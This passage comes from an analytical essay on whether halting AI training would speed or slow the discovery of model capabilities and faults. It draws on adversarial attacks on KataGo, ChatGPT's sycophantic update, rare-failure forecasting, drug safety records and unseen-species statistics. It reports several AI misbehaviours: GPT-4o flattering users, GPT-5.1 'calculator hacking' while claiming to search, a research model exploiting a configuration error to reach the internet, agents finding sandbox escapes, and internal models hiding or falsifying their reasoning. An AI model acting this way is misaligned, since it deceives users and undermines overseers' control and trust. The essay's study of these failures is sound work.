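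The fault doesn't affect facts that are in the prompt. If an archivist fine-tunes a model on the sentence "John Pugh's mother was Ann Rees", the model may be unable to name Ann Rees's son, but it can if she puts the same sentence in the prompt. With the weights frozen, a scaffold that looks up the right page and adds it to the prompt would solve most of her problem.

### The Go program that lost its rings

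Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, plays far better than any human, and many professionals study with it. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

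The attacking program won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often only one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of these games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of heavy use. KataGo's weights kept changing over those years, but the trick also worked on ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two other programs that KataGo had overtaken in 2019.

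Ordinary players had little chance of finding the attack on KataGo, because it begins with moves that would lose to a beginner, and people who want to win avoid such moves. The attacking program learned only from games against KataGo, so it had not learned to avoid them.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games with positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it could beat the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two repairs of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table shows how attackers performed after new training against a repaired version. More search steps per move make KataGo stronger.

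| Version attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, repaired | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, repaired further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, repaired further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

A newly trained attacker beat the research version in 81% of games at 512 search steps, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness. The repairs made attacks harder, and networks newer than May 2024 may resist them better. Still, eighteen months after the first repair, a superhuman program was losing more than half its games to an attacker that exploited a fault a novice can learn to avoid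 in minutes.

If KataGo's weights were frozen, its users could only give it more time to search. At 10 million search steps per move, it takes over an hour to make each move, even on expensive home computers, and it still lost 72% of its games.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, with new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

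The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as people often like being agreed with. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people could notice the flattery at once.

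OpenAI also said that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A change in what people ask can make a minor fault serious, even if the model stays the same. For example, an over-agreeable model does much more harm to someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage than to someone who wants a recipe.

### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million answers. In 10,000 independent tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. In a billion uses, it would happen about a thousand times.

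Passing every test is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still easily be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This assumes that the test questions resemble what people really ask.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a small test by estimating each question's chance of producing a bad answer, however small, instead of recording only whether it did. Some questions are much riskier than others, and the riskiest of 100,000 questions will usually be worse than the riskiest of 1,000. They found that the highest risk grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases.

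A question's chance of producing the behaviour can be written as 10 to the power −*k*. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces the behaviour once in a million answers (*k* = 6), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 answers (*k* = 4). Increasing the number of questions tenfold has multiplied *k* by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a *k* of 2.67, or one bad answer in about 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a *k* of 1.78, or one in about 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest test questions and then extended it. The line relates log(1/*n*), where 1/*n* is the share of questions at least as risky as a given one, to the score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is that question's chance of producing the behaviour.

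The researchers tested this method on Anthropic models from 2024, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test questions to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer to any one question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method based on a bell curve had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous error, forecasting too low, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

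They also used samples of as few as 100 questions to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across deployments of up to 500,000. Forecasts from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these tests counted only one particular harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller test of full answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would produce harmful information in more than half of its answers.

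A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 20 is still more useful than assuming that a clean test means no risk. But going from 500,000 questions to a billion means extrapolating by another factor of 2,000, and nobody has checked the method over that range. The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question. Above all, the tester has to say in advance which behaviour to look for, and no one in 2020 would have thought to estimate how often GPT-3 fails to reverse a fact.

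Later work has addressed parts of this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a single question leads to harm that takes less compute. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real chats between users and an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the faults. This method makes the questions realistic and lets testers find faults they hadn't listed. It would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search.

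Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were usually better for the rates that changed most. Their worst miss was on calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. They blame this mostly on differences between their simulation and the real product, which they think they can fix. Even then, a simulation of a million conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

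### Warnings and withdrawals of medicines

Medicines have the same problem. Companies test a new drug on selected patients for a limited time, and then far more people take it, including people unlike those in the trials. When a serious danger emerges, the FDA can require a "black box" warning, the strongest kind, or the drug can be withdrawn from the market.

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 45 of them (8%) gained a black box warning and 16 (3%) were withdrawn from the market, including five that had both outcomes. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of the warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven years.

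A later, longer study by Lasser and other researchers, reported in The Hospitalist, found longer delays. Of 748 drugs approved up to 2009, 114 (15%) gained black box warnings and 32 (4%) left the market for safety reasons. Half of the warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and one withdrawal came after about 30. The 12-year figure isn't strictly comparable with the seven-year one, which also includes withdrawals, and these tend to come earlier. But one would expect some of the increase from watching drugs for longer, and the recorded delays in finding faults in AI models are probably too short because the models haven't been watched for long.

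Canada's record on withdrawals is similar. *How safe are new drugs?* counts 22 withdrawals among 528 drugs approved there between 1990 and 2009, or 4%.

The speed of approval may matter too. In 1992 the United States passed a law to speed up the FDA's decisions. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compares drugs approved before and after the law. New warnings and withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. Other things changed over those years, including how closely people watched for side effects, so the law may not have caused the increase.

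People should find faults in AI models faster than they find the side effects of drugs. A model's bad answer appears at once, while some side effects take years to develop. An AI company can also search its records for a fault, whereas the FDA depends largely on doctors' reports, and Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of bad reactions reach it. However, the user of a language model may never learn that an answer was wrong, whereas a doctor usually knows that a patient has fallen ill, even if the cause is unclear.

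Because of these figures, Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002) extended a patients' group's recommended wait before taking most new drugs from five years to seven. Nobody could follow such a rule with AI models today, because companies replace them too quickly. If training stopped, a cautious hospital could wait for others to find a model's faults and still adopt the best one available.

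### Would people find faults faster than they met new ones?

Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses, and people recognise and report one occurrence in a hundred. On average, the first report will come with the hundredth occurrence. Faster adoption would bring that report sooner, but wouldn't reduce the average number of occurrences before it.

| Uses per year | Occurrences per year | Average wait for the first report | Occurrences by then |
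|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10,000 | About 4 days | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | About 5 weeks | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 | 100 years | 100 |

Faster adoption shortens the wait, but only better checking reduces the number of people who encounter the fault before someone reports it. If people reported one occurrence in ten, that number would fall to ten. The last row could describe a fault that appears only in one small trade, and it might stay hidden until everyone now working in that trade has left.

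After a fault is first reported, the harm it does depends on how quickly someone can fix it. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery within hours by changing its standing instructions, which would still be possible if the weights were frozen. Three years of retraining have not clearly fixed the reversal curse, and KataGo's developer fixed one version of its weakness, but attackers then found another.

A halt would also change how many new faults appear. Under a weight freeze, the number of weaknesses left to find would fall as people found them and worked around them. Under a new-model halt, companies could still release updates like the one in April 2025, each with its own faults.

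Faults can also pass from one model to the next before anyone understands them. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of replies but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", and the habit had spread to replies without it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, some months later, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could spread in the same way. A pause between models would have given OpenAI time to find the cause before training the next one.

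Even with fixed weights, people would keep finding previously unseen faults as they used the models for new jobs and with new tools. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods, so shifts in what people asked explain only part of the variation.

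Under a weight freeze, then, people would probably find the common and obvious faults faster than new uses exposed others. Faults that look like correct answers could stay hidden longer. Hardly anyone would report the surnames that the archivist's model invents where the ink has faded, and a hundred archives might use the model for years before one of them noticed.

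## Would a halt speed up the search or slow it down?

A halt would probably speed up long projects on existing models and reduce the number of easy discoveries that follow each new release. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Searches run by AI models could matter more than either, but so far they work best in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The pauses of 2026 were too short and too narrow to test any of this.

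### Why long work on one model rarely pays

Some people in AI safety argue that fast progress keeps people from exploring existing models more fully. They estimate that companies spend a little under a year on each base model and only a few months on each flagship version built from it. Once a better or cheaper model is out, few people can justify more work on the old one. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years, from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to programming agents in 2025 and 2026.

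Suppose a group of archives pays a programmer £60,000 to spend six months building a scaffold that will save them £5,000 a month. They need to use it for a year to get their money back. If a new model makes the scaffold pointless eight months after the work began, they will have used it for two months and saved £10,000. They might sensibly decide not to build it, because the next model may read the registers well without it. After a halt they would have no reason to wait, and they could use the scaffold for years.

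This applies only to slow and expensive work. Someone who can try a new prompt in five minutes will do so whether or not a better model is coming. Some slow work also keeps its value when the model changes. A set of carefully checked transcripts, for example, is just as useful for testing the next model, so archives have good reason to make one even now.

People who make this argument often compare AI with computer chips. For decades, manufacturers made processors faster by shrinking the transistors and running them at higher speeds. In the mid-2000s heat stopped them from raising the speed much further, so they began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. If AI developers could no longer train larger models, they might likewise turn to methods they have neglected.

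But multi-core chips were new products, and anyone who already owned a single-core computer gained nothing from them. The comparison therefore fits a scale halt much better than a weight freeze, because a scale halt lets developers build new models. Chip makers also kept increasing their spending on research, whereas AI companies might have less to spend after a halt, especially if investors had funded them because they expected stronger models.

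A halt would also free the chips now used for training. If a company that uses half its chips for training moved that half to answering users, it could use twice as much computation on each answer. At the rough exchange rate of 0.7 described earlier, that is equivalent to about 1.6 times as much training computation (2 to the power 0.7), or less than four months of fivefold annual growth. The company could make this modest gain only once. It might do more for discovery by cutting prices instead, so that more people could afford to try the model on unusual jobs. Under a new-model halt or a scale halt, developers would want many of the freed chips for other training.

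### What new releases contribute

The opposite view is that people find things because new models keep arriving. A release brings attention and money, and some uses become worth trying only once a model is reliable enough. On the day GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, users found that it could play chess. Lawyers started using OpenAI's Codex agent in large numbers only in 2026, probably partly because the models had improved.

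People also learn from new models what to look for in old ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra, a model the company had not yet released. One was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which had been an open question. These groups are algebraic structures that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quoted a report that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since proved the same result in ordinary chat windows. He argued that often the only barrier is asking the right question.

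If the report is right, Sol and Fable already had this ability before anyone knew about it. But people gave them the problem because Astra had solved it. They also knew which answer was correct, which saves a model from spending hours trying to prove the opposite. A halt would leave abilities like this in the older models but remove one of the best ways of noticing them.

Some surges of interest don't need a new model. According to Quanta Magazine, an AI-generated solution from earlier in 2026 drew on an unexpected branch of mathematics, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. In September the mathematician Terence Tao said that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. These rushes could continue during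 a halt, but they go to problems that are already famous, not to obscure material such as parish registers.

### What happens to a model after its successor appears

The best evidence would come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Researchers could count the new tools, fine-tuned versions and papers for each model in the months before and after a better one came out. Nobody seems to have published a count like this that separates new discoveries from routine use.

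There are only scattered examples, such as the 2024 Llama model that named an article's author in 2026. People who think new models crowd out research on old ones consider BERT and ResNet-50 the last networks anyone explored thoroughly, though much of that exploration involved training new weights.

Even a good count of activity around a model would not show whether a halt would speed up the search or slow it down. If activity fell by 90% when the model's successor appeared, both sides would say they had expected it. We would also need to know what the people who left would have done without a successor. Some would have stayed with the old model, and others would have lost interest in AI and worked on something else.

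### Sixty-eight open problems

Unlike a steam engine or a drug, a language model can help people find new uses for it. It can suggest a task, attempt it and sometimes check the result, and people can run thousands of copies at once. Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of how well this works, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 of them. Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. They had no internet access, and a solution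 counted only if a complete proof or disproof in Lean passed an automatic check.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds, and the total rose to five.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
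| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 cost of the original test, and solved two and a half times as many problems. The successful attempts cost at most about $5,400, or 2.5% of the total, even if each one is counted at the highest price in its range. Most of the rest paid for 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems.

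The low prices that companies quote for discoveries can be misleading because they may leave out the cost of failed attempts. OpenAI put the computation behind Astra's ten results at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to be the price of each one. He noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures but gave no number. In Epoch AI's attempts, the typical success cost a few hundred dollars, but the average cost per solved problem, including failures, was about $44,000.

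The results also support the idea of thresholds. Astra solved problem 74 every time, once for only $47, while each of the other four models failed with $300 to spend. That consistency suggests Astra wasn't just lucky, which its score of two out of 68 could not show alone because it is hardly different from none. The other models may have been able to handle the mathematics but struggled with Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean. In either case, there was a threshold for this test at this budget.

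Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. OpenAI had published many of these together, using an unreleased model to find them. This suggests that a stronger model found more in a few weeks than Epoch AI had found with Astra for an extra $200,000, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company spent on these problems.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

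The release, which OpenAI published on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group solved one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, but some results are only partial and OpenAI chose which to publish.

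OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve.

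A Lean proof doesn't settle whether the paper published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the paper. Hansen thought the Lean version probably solved the problem, so the paper and the code may contain two different proofs.

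Most of this work falls under unapplied capabilities, one of the four kinds of undiscovered thing. People already knew that these models could prove theorems, and OpenAI tried the ability on thousands of new targets. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had also chosen some of the targets, because some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, a model has already done part of what the archivist did when she thought of the registers.

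### When people become the bottleneck

Machines can now produce and check proofs much faster than people can understand them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified it about a day later. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still assumed thirteen steps without proving them.

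People can sometimes use a result that nobody understands. 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on one of OpenAI's October proofs. The proof had spared him some technical difficulties, though he doubted that anyone understood it, and nobody had yet verified it. Someone would have to work through the proof to find a new method in it and apply that method elsewhere.

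If the main limit is how fast people can check and absorb what the models produce, a halt would let them catch up without slowing discovery much. Mathematicians could spend several years on the manuscripts that already exist. Human checking limits most other fields even more, because they have nothing like Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A model could propose a thousand uses for old parish registers in an afternoon, but archivists would have to try each one and compare the results with the originals.

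### Models that test other models

Searching for unknown abilities is harder than working through a list of open problems, because nobody can write the list. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". In each round:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks.
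2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes a program to set and score it.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records a capability if it usually succeeds or a failure if it usually fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task at about 10 cents each. Around 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end. The model solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but it failed at some very simple tasks, such as doing three sums in a row.

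Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too high, but agreed less on very difficult tasks. This disagreement matters because a surprising ability would be most valuable on the hardest tasks.

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as the scientist, it found 2,873 new kinds of task for the same GPT-4o, more than twice as many as the previous scientist had. Many were odder, such as designing a language for creatures that find their way by echoes. Sonnet may have had more ideas, or it may have applied a looser standard, since the scientist also decides what counts as new. If it had more ideas, people could learn more about a fixed model by having different models examine it, even under a weight freeze.

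At 10 cents each, trying the million combinations of document, language and purpose described at the start would cost about $100,000, less than half of what Epoch AI spent on 68 problems. But a task that a model can do may not be useful to anyone. Nobody needs a language for echo-locating creatures, for example, and a model could not identify which of a million results mattered to a county archive. Lu and colleagues' system also tested only short text exchanges. It could not have shown GPT-4o a photograph of a seventeenth-century letter, so it would have missed the retired teacher's discovery.

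The method would probably be most useful for finding faults, since a computer can generate simple tasks with known answers and run them in bulk. Stronger models should also be better at research. After a halt, the best available model would stop improving, but people could still use it to search every older model, which hardly anyone does now.

### What the pauses of 2026 can tell us

OpenAI's autumn pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that on 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning that its employees could run these models again. So the pause had restricted the use of the strongest models as well as their training. In a halt of the kind discussed here, people would keep using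 the models.

OpenAI spent part of the pause looking for weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted systems, and they found several ways to do it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw in February without knowing it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. This is a small example of people turning to existing models when training stops. But OpenAI was looking for security flaws because of the incident, so the example doesn't show that people would search more widely for new uses.

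Anthropic's delay is longer, with its next model put off until at least January. Alpöge announced his proof that autumn, but he had been working with Claude for months, so the proof should not be credited to the delay.

Neither pause gave people outside these companies a reason to change their plans. Rival developers kept training, and everyone expected better models within months. The archives in the example would still have been right not to pay for their scaffold, because they would have expected a new model before the scaffold paid for itself. The crowding-out argument implies a change only when people believe no better model is coming for years. An 11-day pause could not produce that belief, and even a year-long halt might not if everyone knew when it would end.

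### Stronger models that nobody has released

Unreleased models might also give the search new material after a halt began. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

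The sources are anonymous, and employees may overrate a model they fear. But there is public evidence that such models exist. Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, and the 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

None of the three kinds of halt would prevent a company from releasing a model it had already trained. If OpenAI released one a year into a weight freeze, millions of people would start exploring it without knowing what it could do, and the number of easy discoveries would jump again. Anyone measuring how quickly discoveries slow down would have to count from that release instead of from the start of the halt. People would also stop believing that the models they had were the best they would get, so they might put off long projects until they were sure no more releases were coming.

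The companies might instead keep these models to themselves. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle course, in which outsiders could use them only through products for business, science and mathematics. That would probably yield many more proofs, but it would exclude most of the people who find unexpected uses. An archivist with access only to a mathematics product, for example, couldn't discover that the model reads faded ink. In medicine, practising doctors discovered more than half of the new uses for 29 drugs.

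Restricted access would delay the discovery of faults too, because fewer people would be able to notice them. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it, which would make tests inside the company less reliable. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If governments or companies imposed a halt because they could not control such models, they would be unlikely to allow their release until they could. Most of what those models can do would stay unexplored until then.

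## Can the undiscovered part be estimated?

Statisticians could estimate part of what remains undiscovered. They could use a good record of what people use a model for to forecast how often new kinds of use will appear soon, and to set a lower limit, but not an upper one, on how many kinds remain. Nobody seems to have published a suitable record for any AI model, and the closest study so far mostly counted things that models could name, such as theorems and diseases.

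### Butterflies and Shakespeare

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years there. Corbet had caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later found a formula that answers his question by alternately adding and subtracting these numbers (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, *Estimating the number of unseen species*, 2015). The sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … comes to 75 new species.

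Statisticians call this the unseen species problem. The species that Corbet caught only once are the most informative, because he came close to missing each of them. If many species turned up only once, he must have missed others that were just as rare.

Two simpler formulas use the same idea. Let *n* be the number of observations, *f*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice.

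By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. The estimate works because any of the *n* observations could equally well have come last, and the last one would have been new only if it were one of those *f*₁.

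The second formula, published by Anne Chao in 1984, estimates that at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) kinds are unseen. Suppose each kind turns up at random, *λ* times on average in the sample. The chances of seeing it zero times, once and twice are then e^(−*λ*), *λ*e^(−*λ*) and *λ*²e^(−*λ*)/2. If *λ* is the same for every kind, the number unseen is *f*₁/*λ*, where *f*₁ is the number seen once. *λ* is 2*f*₂/*f*₁, where *f*₂ is the number seen twice, so the number unseen is exactly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If some kinds are rarer than others, the unseen ones are mostly the rarest, and there are more of them than the formula gives.

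Efron and Thisted (1976), in a paper also called *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied such methods to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different. He used 14,376 of these only once and 4,343 twice. The alternating sum predicts that the same amount of newly discovered Shakespeare would contain about 11,430 words not found in the known works. Efron and Thisted estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used. Chao's formula gives a weaker lower limit of about 23,800 from the same counts.

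They also explained why it is impossible to set an upper limit. Shakespeare could have known another million words so rare that a body of work the size of his would contain only one of them on average. His surviving works would look almost the same whether or not he knew those words.

### An invented log of 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company logs 10,000 tasks that people gave a model in one year and sorts them into 400 kinds. Of these, 120 kinds appear once and 40 appear twice.

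The Good–Turing estimate is 120/10,000, so only about 1.2% of further tasks would be of a new kind. Chao's formula gives at least 120²/(2 × 40) = 180 unseen kinds. With the 400 known ones, that makes at least 580, so at least 31% of all kinds are undiscovered. Each unseen kind would turn up only about once in 15,000 tasks on average, so someone watching the log might wrongly conclude that people had finished exploring the model.

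The true number could be far higher. Almost the same log could come from a world with 10,000 more kinds, each occurring once in a million tasks. About 100 of these would have appeared once by chance, and somewhat more common kinds could account for the other 20 single sightings and the 40 pairs. The 1.2% estimate would still be about right. For this reason, Lladser, Gouet and Reeder, who were studying microbes, preferred to estimate the share of an environment that belongs to unseen species rather than the number of those species (*Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, 2011).

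In a search for faults, a kind of task seen only once may be nearly as worrying as one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations that a system has encountered too few times to be trusted in. In the invented log, kinds seen once should make up about 2*f*₂/*n*, or 0.8%, of further tasks. Including the kinds never seen brings the total to about 2%.

Both formulas depend on the rarest sightings, and small samples give unreliable counts of these. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. It names six oil-producing countries, three of them once and two twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%, close to the true value of 21% assumed in the example. But Chao's formula estimates only about two unseen answers, while the example assumes 21. If one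 of the answers given twice had come up only once, the formula's estimate would have been eight.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?", two questions that people often confuse. The second covers a set period, such as the first five years of a halt, and is easier to answer.

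Good and Toulmin's sum works well for a further search no longer than the first. Beyond that, it multiplies the counts by rapidly growing powers, so small chance variations in the data can overwhelm the estimate. For a further search ten times as long as the first, it multiplies the number of kinds seen nine times by a billion. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoother versions of the sum can reach further, up to a multiple of the original sample that grows with log *n*, and that no method can do better without extra assumptions. That multiple grows so slowly that doubling the reach of a forecast based on 10,000 tasks would require the company to have about 100 million tasks.

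For longer forecasts, researchers have to make an assumption about the kinds too rare to have appeared yet. Eriksson assumes a power law, in which ever rarer kinds keep appearing in a regular pattern. If people have seen *S* kinds and then search *r* times as long again, they should find about *S*((1 + *r*)^*α* − 1) new ones. He estimates *α* as the share of known kinds seen only once, which is 120/400, or 0.3, in the invented log. The table compares this forecast with one that assumes exactly 180 equally rare kinds remain.

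| Further tasks | Further years at the same rate | New kinds if 180 equally rare ones remain | New kinds under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 88 | 92 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 156 | 206 |
| 90,000 | 9 | 180 | 398 |
| 990,000 | 99 | 180 | 1,192 |

After one more year, nobody could tell the two cases apart. By the tenth year of the log, the search would be practically over in the first case, but under the power law people would still be finding about 25 new kinds a year. Mollick's ten years could be about right or far too short, and people couldn't know which from the first year's log.

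### What models can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied such an estimator to nine language models. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask a model the same question thousands of times, such as a request for 20 theorems.
2. Check the answers against outside sources and discard any that are invented.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
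4. Count how many items appeared once, twice and so on.
5. Use a smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's sum to predict how many more would appear if the questioning went on 100 times as long.

They asked each model for theorems 30,000 times, for diseases 3,000 times, and for a possible application of language models 1,000 times. The table gives results for six of the nine models.

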